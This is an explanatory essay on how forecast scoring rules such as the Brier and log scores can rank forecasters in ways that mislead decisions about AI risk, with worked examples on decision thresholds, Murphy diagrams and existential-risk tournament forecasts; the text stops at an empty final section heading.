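# When better-scoring forecasts lead to worse decisions about AI risk

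## How forecasts are scored and how decisions use them

A probabilistic forecast gives the chance of a future event as a number, such as an 80% chance of rain tomorrow or a 3% chance that a certain AI model will cause a serious accident within a year. Weather services publish these forecasts every day. Large competitions have extended the practice to politics and war, and forecasters now put probabilities on the dangers of AI. Anyone who wants to act on these forecasts has to decide whose to trust. People usually decide by average accuracy, which means scoring each forecaster on many questions and ranking them by their mean score.

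In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed a score that forecasting competitions still use. He opened the paper with a complaint already familiar to meteorologists, that the best-scoring forecasts may not be the most useful ones. This complaint matters more for forecasts of AI risk than for forecasts of rain, because a few unlikely outcomes account for most of the possible harm from AI.

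### Questions and scores

A forecasting question is a question about the future with written rules for deciding the answer. *Compromising improves forecasting*, a reanalysis of data from one large competition, lists two from 2011: whether Joseph Kabila would still be president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo at the end of January 2012, and whether a foreign force would attack or enter Iran before September 2012. A question "resolves" when its answer becomes clear under the rules. The Iran question could resolve yes as soon as a foreign force attacked or entered the country, but it could resolve no only after the deadline had passed.

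Good rules for resolving forecasting questions are hard to write. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, give the example of Syria, where analysts were still arguing in 2023 over whether the uneasy truces in some regions amounted to an end of hostilities. A question about a "serious AI accident" raises the same problem, because someone must specify in advance what counts as serious and who judges whether the AI caused the accident.

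Once a question has resolved, the forecast can get a score. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier} = (p - y)^2.$$

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who said 80% scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ if the event happens and $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$ if it doesn't. The forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Brier's own version adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are twice as large and run from 0 to 2. His worked example has ten rain forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster's score, halved to match the scale used here, is about 0.095. Someone who had said 30% all ten times would have scored 0.21.

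The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Here 80% costs $-\ln 0.8 = 0.22$ if the event happens and $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$ if it doesn't. Lower is again better. The two scores differ most at the extremes:

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Log, event happens | Log, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
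| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |

Moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% barely increases the Brier penalty if the forecast turns out wrong. The same move increases the log score's penalty by 2.3, and a wrong forecast of 100% gets an infinite penalty. The forecasting website Metaculus bases its scores on the log score, with the sign flipped so that higher is better. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site avoids infinities by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%.

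### Why honesty pays

Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters get the best score they can expect by stating the probability they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is $q$ but states $p$. The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = p^2 - 2pq + q$$
$$= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster cannot control the last term. The first term is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise, so reporting a probability higher or lower than the one the forecaster believes makes the expected score worse.

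Many scores that look reasonable fail this test. Metaculus gives the example of a simple score that awards forecasters as many points as the probability they gave to the right answer. The chance of rolling a six with a fair die is about 17%, and a forecaster who reports that probability earns 0.72 points on average. A forecaster who says 5% earns 0.80 on average, and one who says 0% earns even more.

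A proper scoring rule can also easily stop being proper when scores are averaged over time. Take a Metaculus question on whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. Forecasters can revise their answers while it is open, and the site averages their scores over that period. If the average stopped on the day of a landing, forecasters could improve their expected score by saying nearly 100% at first and lowering it later, whatever they believed, because the early days would make up a large share of the average only if a landing came early. Metaculus prevents this by scoring each day between an early resolution and the planned closing date as zero.

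In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit the first clear statement of propriety to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. They also point out that a forecaster who reports the true probabilities will beat everyone else in the long run under any proper score, but that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, however many questions they answer.

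### Calibration, and telling cases apart

A good average score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. Suppose 30 of 100 questions resolve yes. Ann says 30% on every one. She is calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities match how often the events happen, but she cannot tell a likely case from an unlikely one. Her Brier score is 0.21. Ben says 60% on 40 of the questions, and 24 of those happen. He says 10% on the other 60, and 6 of those happen. He is also calibrated, but he separates the likely cases from the unlikely ones, which improves his score to 0.15. Carl sorts the questions exactly as Ben does but says 90% where Ben says 60%, and this overconfidence gives him a score of 0.186.

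Carl's forecasts are easier to correct than Ann's. A user who learns of his habit can read his 90% as 60% and recover Ben's forecasts, but no relabelling of Ann's numbers will separate the cases she lumped together. Statisticians call the ability to sort cases discrimination or resolution (which is unrelated to a question resolving). The Brier score splits exactly into parts for the difficulty of the questions, calibration and discrimination. In *The Brier score and its decomposition*, Kolassa works through an example with 64 forecasts and 30 events. Difficulty contributes 0.249, imperfect calibration adds 0.012, and discrimination subtracts 0.061, giving a score of 0.199. The difficulty part is by far the largest, and it depends only on the questions.

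### Tournaments and superforecasters

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions and are ranked by score. IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, funded the best-known one, which ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university groups competed for the best Brier score, and the Good Judgment Project won every year. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* reports that thousands of people made more than a million forecasts in the tournament, on questions that typically resolved within twelve months. Part of the Good Judgment Project's method, as Mellers and colleagues describe, was to put the most accurate 2% of its volunteers each year, the "superforecasters", together in teams. If these people had ranked highest through luck, their scores should have fallen back towards the average the next year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters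 as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that this did not happen in either of two consecutive years, over hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics. Their success therefore reflected lasting skill, at least on questions that resolve within about a year.

AI systems now have much of this skill too. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's running benchmark. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the winning team, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores in that comparison date from a single exercise in 2024. Wilson (2026) reported on a contest with fresh human forecasts in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and found that ten professional forecasters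 beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that it is still unclear how quickly this success decays on less traditional kinds of question.

### When a probability is high enough to act on

Suppose an AI company has a new model ready. Delaying the release by a month for extra safety tests would cost 20 million dollars. If the model has a dangerous flaw, releasing it now would cause 1 billion dollars of harm, and the tests would catch the flaw in time. (The figures are invented.) How likely must the flaw be before the delay is worth it?

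Call the cost of acting $C$ and the loss it prevents $L$. Delaying costs $C$ whether or not the flaw exists. Releasing now costs $L$ with probability $p$, so $pL$ on average. Delay is the cheaper course when

$$pL > C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

Here $C/L$ is 20 million over 1 billion, or 2%. This is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting. The rule comes from weather forecasting. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) applies it to a governor deciding whether to evacuate a city before a possible hurricane.

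The threshold depends on the user's options and losses, not on the forecaster. If the tests would catch the flaw only half the time, they prevent half as much loss on average and the threshold doubles to 4%. If the tests would always catch the flaw but the company expects to pay only 100 million of the billion in damage, its private threshold is 20%, while a regulator who counts everybody's losses stays at 2%. At a forecast of 10%, the regulator would want the delay and the company would not, even though both understand the forecast correctly.

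The rule is a simplification. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson identifies two of its assumptions: that the consequences can be put into numbers, and that the user cares only about average expense over the long run. Both are doubtful when the loss is a catastrophe that nobody can average over many decisions. For a decision-maker who especially fears very large losses, Richardson replaces money with a measure of how bad each outcome would be. That would usually lower the threshold but not remove it.

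It also explains why users need probabilities. Palmer and Richardson compared two kinds of forecast of whether more than 5 millimetres of rain would fall in a day, over Europe in the summer of 2014. One gave a yes or no from a single detailed run of the weather model, and the other gave a probability from many runs. For users with very low or very high thresholds, the yes-or-no forecast was no more useful than knowing how often that much rain usually falls. The probabilities were useful to a much wider range of users.

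### Where the score and the decision part

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished the quality of a forecast, meaning how well it matches what happens, from its value, meaning the benefit decision-makers get from using it. For a single user with a single threshold, quality can be a poor guide to value. Suppose the company with the 2% threshold is deciding whether to release a model that turns out to have no flaw. A forecast of 3% scores far better than one of 60% (0.0009 against 0.36), but the company would have delayed the release on either. A forecast of 1% scores 0.0001, almost the same as the 3% forecast, but the company would have released the model on it.

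The same thing happens at other thresholds. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares formulas for merging two people's probabilities into one. Given reports of 0.3 and 0.8, the formulas returned values from 0.55 to 0.86. A user who acts above 0.5 would act on any of these values, but whether a user who acts above 0.7 would act depends on the formula.

There is an exact link between the Brier score and decisions, and it shows where the trouble comes from. Write $\theta$ for a user's threshold and measure losses as fractions of $L$. Acting when nothing happens wastes $\theta$. Failing to act when the event happens costs $1-\theta$ more than acting would have. Now imagine users spread evenly over every threshold from 0 to 1, all acting on the same forecast $p$. If the event does not happen, everyone with a threshold below $p$ has acted for nothing. If it does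 happen, everyone with a threshold above $p$ has been caught out. Adding up their losses, and doubling to fix the scale, gives

$$\int_0^p 2\theta\,d\theta = p^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \int_p^1 2(1-\theta)\,d\theta = (1-p)^2,$$

which is the Brier score in each case. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, set out this result for thunderstorm forecasts, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the general version: every strictly proper score is an average of such losses, and the scores differ in how much weight they put on each threshold. The log score leans towards the two ends. By the formula in Loveday and colleagues, it gives a threshold of 2% about thirteen times the weight of a threshold of 50%, where the Brier score treats them alike.

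This averaging suits a weather service. Its public includes farmers, airports and commuters, who act at many different thresholds, so a forecast that scores well on average is useful to them as a group. The AI company is one user with one decision, and it needs to know whether the probability for this one model is above or below 2%. Under the Brier score, all the thresholds below 5% together carry a twentieth of the weight, and the company's is only one of them. A forecaster's average score also combines errors of every size, on every question in the set, at thresholds the company does not have.

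## How the forecaster with the better score can give the worse advice

A proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best by stating what they believe, doesn't prevent this. It only guarantees that the true probabilities will score best in the long run. Nobody who forecasts AI accidents knows those probabilities, so in practice any two forecasters being compared are both somewhat wrong, and the rule's propriety doesn't determine which of them should rank higher.

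### Two forecasters and a hundred releases

Suppose AI companies are about to release 100 models. The chance of serious harm is 50% for 50 of them and 15% for the other 50. (These invented chances are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic easy.) Testing a model costs $1 million and reliably prevents a loss of $10 million, so the decision threshold is 10%. Anyone who knew the true chances would test all 100 models.

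Forecaster A says 50% for the riskier group and 5% for the safer one. Forecaster B says 70% and 15%. Each is exactly right about one group and wrong about the other. The expected Brier score is again the squared error plus $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is now the true chance, so the averages over the two groups are

$$A:\ \tfrac12\left[(0.50-0.50)^2 + 0.25\right] + \tfrac12\left[(0.05-0.15)^2 + 0.1275\right] = 0.194$$

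$$B:\ \tfrac12\left[(0.70-0.50)^2 + 0.25\right] + \tfrac12\left[(0.15-0.15)^2 + 0.1275\right] = 0.209$$

A wins. A also wins on the log score, by 0.593 to 0.602.

A company that trusts A spends 50 million dollars testing the 50 riskier models and releases the other 50 untested, because A's 5% forecast for them is below the threshold. On average, 7.5 of the untested models do harm, which costs 75 million dollars. A company that trusts B tests all 100 models.

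| | Riskier 50 (true chance 50%) | Safer 50 (true chance 15%) | Brier | Log | Expected cost (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | says 50%, so test | says 5%, so release | 0.194 | 0.593 | 125 |
| B | says 70%, so test | says 15%, so test | 0.209 | 0.602 | 100 |

B's error is 20 percentage points and A's is 10. The Brier score squares errors, so B's adds four times as much to the penalty. But a company that tests models above a 10% threshold will test them whether the forecast is 50% or 70%. A's error lowers the forecast from 15% to 5%, below the threshold, so 50 models go untested.

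B doesn't deserve much credit for this, though. A third forecaster who knew only that 32.5% of all releases do harm, and forecast 32.5% every time, would also lead the company to test everything and pay 100 million. That forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.219, the worst of the three. A has the best score, but following A's advice costs the company more than following either of the others'.

A can give the better advice at a different threshold. If testing cost $6 million per model, the threshold would be 60%. B's followers would then spend $300 million testing the riskier group to prevent an average loss of $250 million, while A's followers would skip the tests. The two forecasts lead to different actions only for users with thresholds between 5% and 15%, who do better with B, and between 50% and 70%, who do better with A. The Brier score gives thresholds in both ranges equal weight,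 and A scores better because the upper range is wider and B's mistake there is bigger.

Scoring the two only on the releases that did harm would not fix this, since it would reward anyone who said 100% every time.

### Proper scores that disagree

The Brier and log scores both rank A above B, but other proper scores rank B above A. Since a proper score is a weighted average of users' losses at different thresholds, anyone can build a new one by choosing new weights. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five such scores as training signals for language models. One of them, Beta(2,8), puts most of its weight on low thresholds. It penalizes A's error about fifteen times as much as B's, so B scores much better. More data would not settle the disagreement, since the scores being compared are already long-run averages.

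The Brier and log scores can also rank the same two forecasts differently. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proved that an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size get the same expected Brier score, while the one closer to 50% gets the better expected log score. If the true chance of harm is 15%, forecasts of 5% and 25% tie on the expected Brier score, but 25% does better on the log score. If the second forecast is 26% instead, the 5% forecast has the better Brier score (0.1375 to 0.1396, where lower is better), and the 26% forecast has the better log score (0.458 to 0.493, where lower is also better). At a 10% threshold, only the 26% forecast would lead a company to test.

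Forecasts of quantities have the same problem. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) compares two forecasts of outcomes that follow a standard bell curve, one too wide and the other too narrow by the same factor. The wide forecast did better on the log score. The narrow one did better on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to quantities by applying it at every possible cut-off. The two tied on a third strictly proper score. Du concludes that evaluators should always include the log score, because it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. That is a reasonable argument for the log score as a general measure, but it would not have helped the company choosing between A and B.

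It is harder to say how often this happens with real forecasts. Merkle and Steyvers note in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* that researchers often find the choice of score makes little difference, but that they usually compare only a few popular scores. When Merkle and Steyvers tried a much wider family of scores on forecasts of world events, the conclusions varied greatly with the score. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) treats the choice of score as a value judgement about which differences between probabilities matter. It argues for the log score when the forecasts concern extreme weather, and for the quadratic (or Brier) score when a campaign wants to find the closest election races.

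### When the order cannot reverse

Patton (2020), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, showed that every proper score must rank two forecasters the same way if three conditions hold: one forecaster has all the information the other has, and more; both use correct models; and neither model contains errors from being fitted to limited data. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking may depend on which score is used.

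Suppose a forecaster knows everything her rival knows, and her probabilities are correct given everything she knows. Then her advice is, on average, at least as good as her rival's. She could work out whatever action the rival's forecast would lead a user to take, and her own forecast leads the user to the action with the lowest expected loss given all her information. This holds for a user with any threshold. Since a proper score is a weighted average over thresholds, she also does at least as well as her rival on every proper score. The argument doesn't require the rival to be calibrated.

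Ann and Ben from the previous section are an example of this. Ann said 30% on all 100 questions. Ben said 60% on 40 of them and 10% on the rest, and both were calibrated. Take a user with a threshold of 20%, and measure costs in units of the loss from one event. With Ann's forecasts, this user acts all 100 times, at a cost of 20. With Ben's, the user acts 40 times, at a cost of 8, and suffers the 6 events that occur among the questions Ben rated at 10%, for a total of 14. At a threshold of 40%, the total is 30 with Ann's forecasts and 22 with Ben's. At 5% the totals are equal because the user always acts, and there is no threshold at which Ann's forecasts give a lower total than Ben's.

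A simulation in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) gives the same result. Its made-up forecasters LowInfoLucy, ModInfoMuli and HighInfoHannah had successively more information, and each used it perfectly. Both strictly proper scores tested ranked Hannah above Muli and Muli above Lucy. They also ranked Hannah above PessimisticPenny and OptimisticOmar, who had the same information as Hannah but used it badly. A score that was not proper ranked Penny first.

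Forecasters of AI risk are unlikely to meet Patton's conditions. One might know a company's unpublished test results while another knows the accident record of the chemical industry, so neither has all of the other's information. Patton shows what can happen then by simulating an outcome that depends on two independent events. A mild event happens half the time and shifts the outcome by 2 points. A crisis happens 5% of the time and lowers it by 5 points. One forecaster can foresee the mild event, the other can foresee the crisis, and both make the best possible use of what they know. All the scores in the comparison reward honesty equally, but the crisis forecaster does better under those that put extra weight on errors at the low end of the scale, where the crises are, and the other forecaster does better under those that put extra weight on errors at the high end.

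Patton found a less dramatic effect in real forecasts of US inflation from 1982 to 2016, made by professional forecasters, consumers and Federal Reserve staff. The Fed staff had the lowest squared error and consumers the highest, but the ranking changed under scores that penalised errors in one direction more than the other. This shows that the ranking can depend on the score, but not which group was really better, because none of the differences was statistically significant. For one pair of individual forecasters, the same person did better under every score Patton tried.

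One can check for this without trying every score by plotting each forecaster's average loss at every threshold. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) recommends this plot and calls it a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster does at least as well on every proper score and for every user. If the curves cross, which forecaster does better depends on the user. For A and B, B's curve would be lower between 5% and 15%, A's would be lower between 50% and 70%, and the two would coincide everywhere else.

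### Scoring the decision instead of the forecast

If the user's decision is known, an evaluator can work out what the user would do on each forecast and add up the losses that those actions would have caused. This is decision-level evaluation. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, point out that the loss to someone who acts optimally on a forecast is still a proper score. However, it doesn't distinguish between forecasts that lead to the same action. With a threshold of 10%, forecasts of 11% and 99% get the same score, so forecasters gain nothing by getting the number right once they are on the correct side of the threshold.

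Raeth and Ludwig used this method to compare two weather models over Europe in 2021: the European weather centre's physical model, which simulates the atmosphere, and ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model trained on past weather. Each model produced 50 possible versions of the weather up to 15 days ahead. For each decision, Raeth and Ludwig averaged the cost of every available action over the 50 versions and chose the action with the lowest average. They then calculated what that action would have cost in the weather that actually came.

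The frost decision was whether a farmer should protect a crop. The temperature that kills the plants ranged from −4°C to 4°C, and the cost of a missed frost relative to needless protection also varied. The two models had about the same CRPS for temperature at 15 days. For hardy crops, which die only in a hard frost, relying on the machine-learning model cut costs by up to 15%. For sensitive crops, it raised them by up to 11%. Two farmers in the same region who grow different crops could therefore have good reason to prefer different models, and they could not have learned this from the CRPS.

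The heat decision was whether a city should take protective measures, with critical temperatures from 30°C to 38°C. The models again had similar general scores, but the machine-learning model's costs were up to 9% lower ten days ahead at the higher temperatures. In the third decision, a wind-farm operator had to promise one of ten levels of power in advance, or shut down, and pay a penalty for any shortfall. The two models' costs were close. Raeth and Ludwig suspect this is because the operator's choices depend on the whole range of wind speeds, which makes the decision rather like a general score.

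The 15% and 11% are the largest differences across many versions of the task. Raeth and Ludwig made up plausible cost functions because they could not find real ones written down. They also checked each model against a different reconstruction of the weather, which could explain part of a small gap. Still, the difference changes sign between hardy and sensitive crops, as the theory predicts for two imperfect forecasters.

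Epidemic forecasts can inform decisions more complicated than whether to act. In *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024) imagined an official dividing 15,000 units of a medical resource among the 50 US states and Washington DC. They used real forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions two weeks ahead, made during the Omicron wave of 2021–22. For each forecast, they calculated the division that would leave the least expected need unmet, which gives every state the same forecast chance of running short. The allocation score is the amount of need that would actually have gone unmet under that division, minus the amount that would have gone unmet even with perfect foresight. Lower scores are better. They compared this score with the weighted interval score, a standard measure in epidemic forecasting that approximates the CRPS.

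Ten models could be compared for 3 January 2022, near the peak of the wave. JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best interval score but the third-worst allocation score. Dividing the supply by its forecasts would have left 1,358 units of avoidable unmet need. CU-select, the best model for allocation, would have left 669, but it came fourth on the interval score. It had generally predicted too few admissions, which worsened that score. But an official dividing a fixed supply needs to know which states will need more than others. In a worked example by Gerding and colleagues, doubling the predicted need in both of two places doesn't change the division. CU-select was better at predicting the states' relative needs, while Bucky's forecasts would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California.

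Over 13 weeks, the two measures disagreed less. Of the nine models with forecasts for every week, the same four ranked highest on both, though in different orders. The best model on the interval score was fourth for allocation. Perhaps more worrying, only one of the nine did better than a rule that uses no forecast and divides the supply by population. That model, an average of many teams' forecasts, left an average of 389 units of avoidable unmet need, compared with 464 under the rule. Like forecaster A, most of the others would have led the official to a worse decision than using no forecast would have.

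The official was imaginary, and the teams didn't know anyone would score them this way. Gerding and colleagues acknowledge that applying such a score after the fact is not strictly proper, and suggest announcing it in advance and asking teams to submit allocations as well. Patton, working from theory, similarly advises whoever commissions forecasts to name the exact score beforehand, because forecasters with imperfect models have to choose where to be accurate. If A had known the tests depended on a 10% threshold, A would have had reason to spend more time on the safer group and less on getting the riskier group exactly right.

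### When the users are many or unknown

The usual defence of general scores is that whoever publishes a forecast rarely knows who will use it. A forecasting website can't calculate every reader's losses. Gerding and colleagues accept this for epidemics, where some users, such as officials deciding what to tell the public about an outbreak, could hardly quantify their losses. Averaging over all thresholds is reasonable when users are as varied as a weather service's. The wind-farm result is some evidence for this, since the two models differed least on the decision that drew on the whole forecast.

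Some of this applies to AI policy, where companies, insurers, regulators and legislators have different thresholds, partly because they disagree enormously about how bad an AI catastrophe would be and how likely a given precaution is to prevent it. An evaluator who picked one threshold for everybody would be taking a side in that disagreement. For a public leaderboard serving all these groups, the Brier score or the log score is easier to defend than a score built around one company's costs.

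But the defence goes too far if it assumes that an unknown threshold is equally likely to be anywhere. The Brier score puts half of its weight on thresholds above 50%, which belong to users who would take a precaution only if harm were more likely than not. People deciding whether to run another safety test or delay a release by a month will mostly have low thresholds, because these measures usually cost far less than the losses they are meant to prevent. Someone who thinks that halting AI development altogether would do nearly as much harm as the disaster it might avert could still reasonably have a high threshold for a halt.

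A rough idea of the threshold is often enough to choose between two forecasters. Suppose a regulator knows only that its threshold for testing is below 50%. Then B is never a worse choice than A, and is the better one if the threshold is between 5% and 15%. The regulator can choose B without settling how bad the harm would be, because A's whole advantage on the Brier score comes from users with thresholds between 50% and 70%.

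A forecasting site could therefore publish a Murphy diagram next to its overall ranking and let each user look up the part of the curve that matters to them. This would work well for thresholds of 10% or 20% on questions that resolve often. Near 1%, telling two forecasters apart would take a very large number of resolved questions, and serious AI accidents have so far been too rare to provide them.

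## Why average scores barely register small probabilities of catastrophe

The best-known forecasts of AI catastrophe are mostly near or below 1%, where average scores are least useful for telling forecasters apart. They come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and domain experts spent several months of 2022 forecasting threats to humanity. One question asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100. The median answer was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among 29 AI experts, according to a summary Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament.

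Suppose 3% is right. The expected Brier penalty for saying 0.38% is the square of the error:

$$(0.03 - 0.0038)^2 \approx 0.0007.$$

A forecaster who gives a fair coin a 60% chance of landing heads has an expected penalty of 0.01, about fifteen times the expected penalty for being eight times too low about human extinction. Luck affects scores far more than either error. If the coin lands heads, the 60% forecast scores 0.16 and a 50% forecast scores 0.25, so one lucky toss gives the 60% forecast an advantage of 0.09, about 130 times the expected penalty for the extinction error.

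Most of the time, the low forecast won't look like an error. If 3% is right, there is a 97% chance that AI does not cause extinction by 2100, and in that case 0.38% gets a better Brier score than 3% (0.00001 against 0.0009). The low forecast scores worse only in the other 3% of cases, when few people, if any, would be alive to calculate the scores. Some superforecasters in the tournament answered exactly zero. If 3% is right, their expected Brier penalty is 0.0009, barely more than for 0.38%.

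The difference between a 3% and a 0.38% risk of extinction is large for anyone paying for prevention. If the loss from extinction is $L$, a programme that would remove a tenth of the risk is worth up to 0.3% of $L$ at the higher risk and up to 0.038% of $L$ at the lower. The justified spending differs about eightfold whatever the value of $L$, as long as the programme removes the same share of the risk in both cases.

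Both groups still gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks. But when asked how to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second in their final answers, Hadshar reports. So the eightfold gap may matter little to a donor choosing between causes, but a government deciding whether to impose a costly restriction on AI would need to know which figure was closer to the truth.

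### What the log score picks up

On the log score, the expected penalty for saying 0.38% when 3% is right is

$$0.03\ln\frac{0.03}{0.0038} + 0.97\ln\frac{0.97}{0.9962} \approx 0.036.$$

Forecasting 60% for the fair coin adds a penalty of 0.020 on the log score. The penalty for the extinction error is therefore nearly twice the penalty for the coin error on the log score, but a fifteenth of it on the Brier score.

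The two penalties shrink at different rates as events get rarer. If the true chance is a small number $q$ and the forecaster says $q/k$, the expected penalties are

$$\text{Brier: } q^2\left(1-\tfrac1k\right)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Log: roughly } q\left(\ln k - 1 + \tfrac1k\right).$$

If the danger becomes ten times rarer and the forecaster is still wrong by the same factor, the Brier penalty falls a hundredfold, while the log penalty falls only tenfold. The expected harm also falls tenfold, so the log penalty stays proportional to it.

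The XPT's forecasts for 2030 are a more extreme case. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by then at 0.0001%, and the median AI expert put it at 0.02%, which is 200 times higher. If the experts' figure is right, the superforecasters' expected Brier penalty is about 0.00000004, or about 1/250,000 of the penalty for the coin. Their expected log penalty is about 0.0009, which is small but visible over a few thousand questions.

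### How many questions would settle the disagreement

The log score also gives the amount of evidence needed to choose between 0.38% and 3%. Start by giving the two views even odds. Each time a question resolves, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two views gave to what happened. The logarithm of that ratio is the difference between their log scores. If 3% is right, the log odds in its favour therefore grow by 0.036 per question on average, and they reach 20 to 1 when

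$$n \times 0.036 = \ln 20 \approx 3.0, \qquad n \approx 83.$$

If 0.38% is right, the average gain is 0.019 per question, and the number of questions needed rises to about 160. Both calculations assume independent questions on which the two sides disagree in this same way. For the 2030 forecasts, the same calculation gives about 3,500 questions if 0.02% is right and about 15,000 if 0.0001% is right.

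Even 83 questions could mislead an observer. A single event multiplies the odds in favour of 3% by almost 8, while each question that resolves no lowers them by less than 3%, so it takes about 78 such questions to cancel one event. If 3% is right, there is an 8% chance that none of the 83 events happens, which would leave the observer with odds of about 9 to 1 in favour of the wrong view.

A series this long is easy to assemble for some rare events, such as crashes of a common type of aircraft, but AI extinction can happen at most once. Asking about 2030, 2050 and 2100 doesn't produce three independent questions, because if humanity survives to 2100, it has also survived past the two earlier dates. Survival to 2100 would move even odds between the two views only to about 1.03 to 1.

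The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. A long record of forecasts on various events with a 1% or 3% chance might therefore show whether a forecaster is generally too pessimistic or too relaxed about rare disasters. It would be much weaker evidence about their AI forecasts in particular, and AI was the topic on which superforecasters and experts differed most in percentage points.

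### The price of a confident miss

The log score's sensitivity can make a ranking depend heavily on which forecasters were unlucky that year. Suppose one forecaster puts 0.1% on an event, her rival says 10%, and it happens. She scores 4.6 points worse than he does on that question. To make up the difference, she would need, on average, about 225 coin tosses on which she gave the correct 50% and he was ten percentage points off. Under the Brier score, 19 tosses would make up for the same miss. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect a miss like this about once in every thousand forecasts of 0.1%.

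Forecasting sites limit the penalty for a wrong forecast by capping how extreme forecasts can be. Metaculus, for example, doesn't allow forecasts below 0.1%, so the worst penalty for a single forecast is 6.9. Caps also protect forecasters when a site settles a question incorrectly. If a site wrongly records a yes once in every thousand questions, nobody should put the chance of a recorded yes much below 0.1%, however unlikely the event itself is.

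But a cap removes distinctions that matter for the rarest dangers. The XPT's two medians for 2030 would both have to be entered as 0.1%, which would hide the two-hundredfold disagreement between them. A user with a decision threshold of 0.01% could not tell from either entry whether the forecast risk was above or below that threshold.

### Asking people for very small numbers

A better score doesn't help if the probabilities people give are unreliable. As part of the XPT research, researchers surveyed the public about human extinction by 2100, using two versions of the question. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but about 1 in 30 million when they gave odds and were shown examples of very unlikely events. The change of wording moved the median by a factor of more than a million, far more than the eightfold difference between the experts and the superforecasters.

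It isn't clear how much of this applies to people who forecast for a living. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, an employee writing in a personal capacity guessed that the effect was weaker in the tournament, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that a weaker effect could still be large, since a thousandfold shift would be far smaller than the public's and would still transform the estimates. The survey also changed the format and the examples at the same time. A commenter proposed separating their effects by giving one group percentages with very rare examples, such as death by lightning, and another group odds with everyday examples, such as rolling a die.

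*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) identified part of this problem before the tournament began. It warned that the tournament would not produce the data it needed unless the scoring rule rewarded fine distinctions between very small probabilities and the questions gave people a reliable way to express them. It also proposed letting forecasters practise on simulated worlds, where they could make judgments below 1% and learn to tell stable systems from ones that might run out of control. Researchers can run a simulation thousands of times, which gives them the long series of outcomes that the real world doesn't, but forecasters who do well in the simulation may not do well on AI.

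The institute has since made the forecasting of low probabilities part of its research programme. The employee called the subject "very little studied" and said that a project on it was under way, and *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better methods of eliciting such forecasts among five topics for future tournaments. In the journal article on the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) still acknowledge limits on what even skilled forecasters can achieve with "rare or unprecedented events". For now, it seems safer to read 0.38% and 3% as rough indications of concern than as measurements accurate to within a factor of eight.

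### The chance of a disaster and its size

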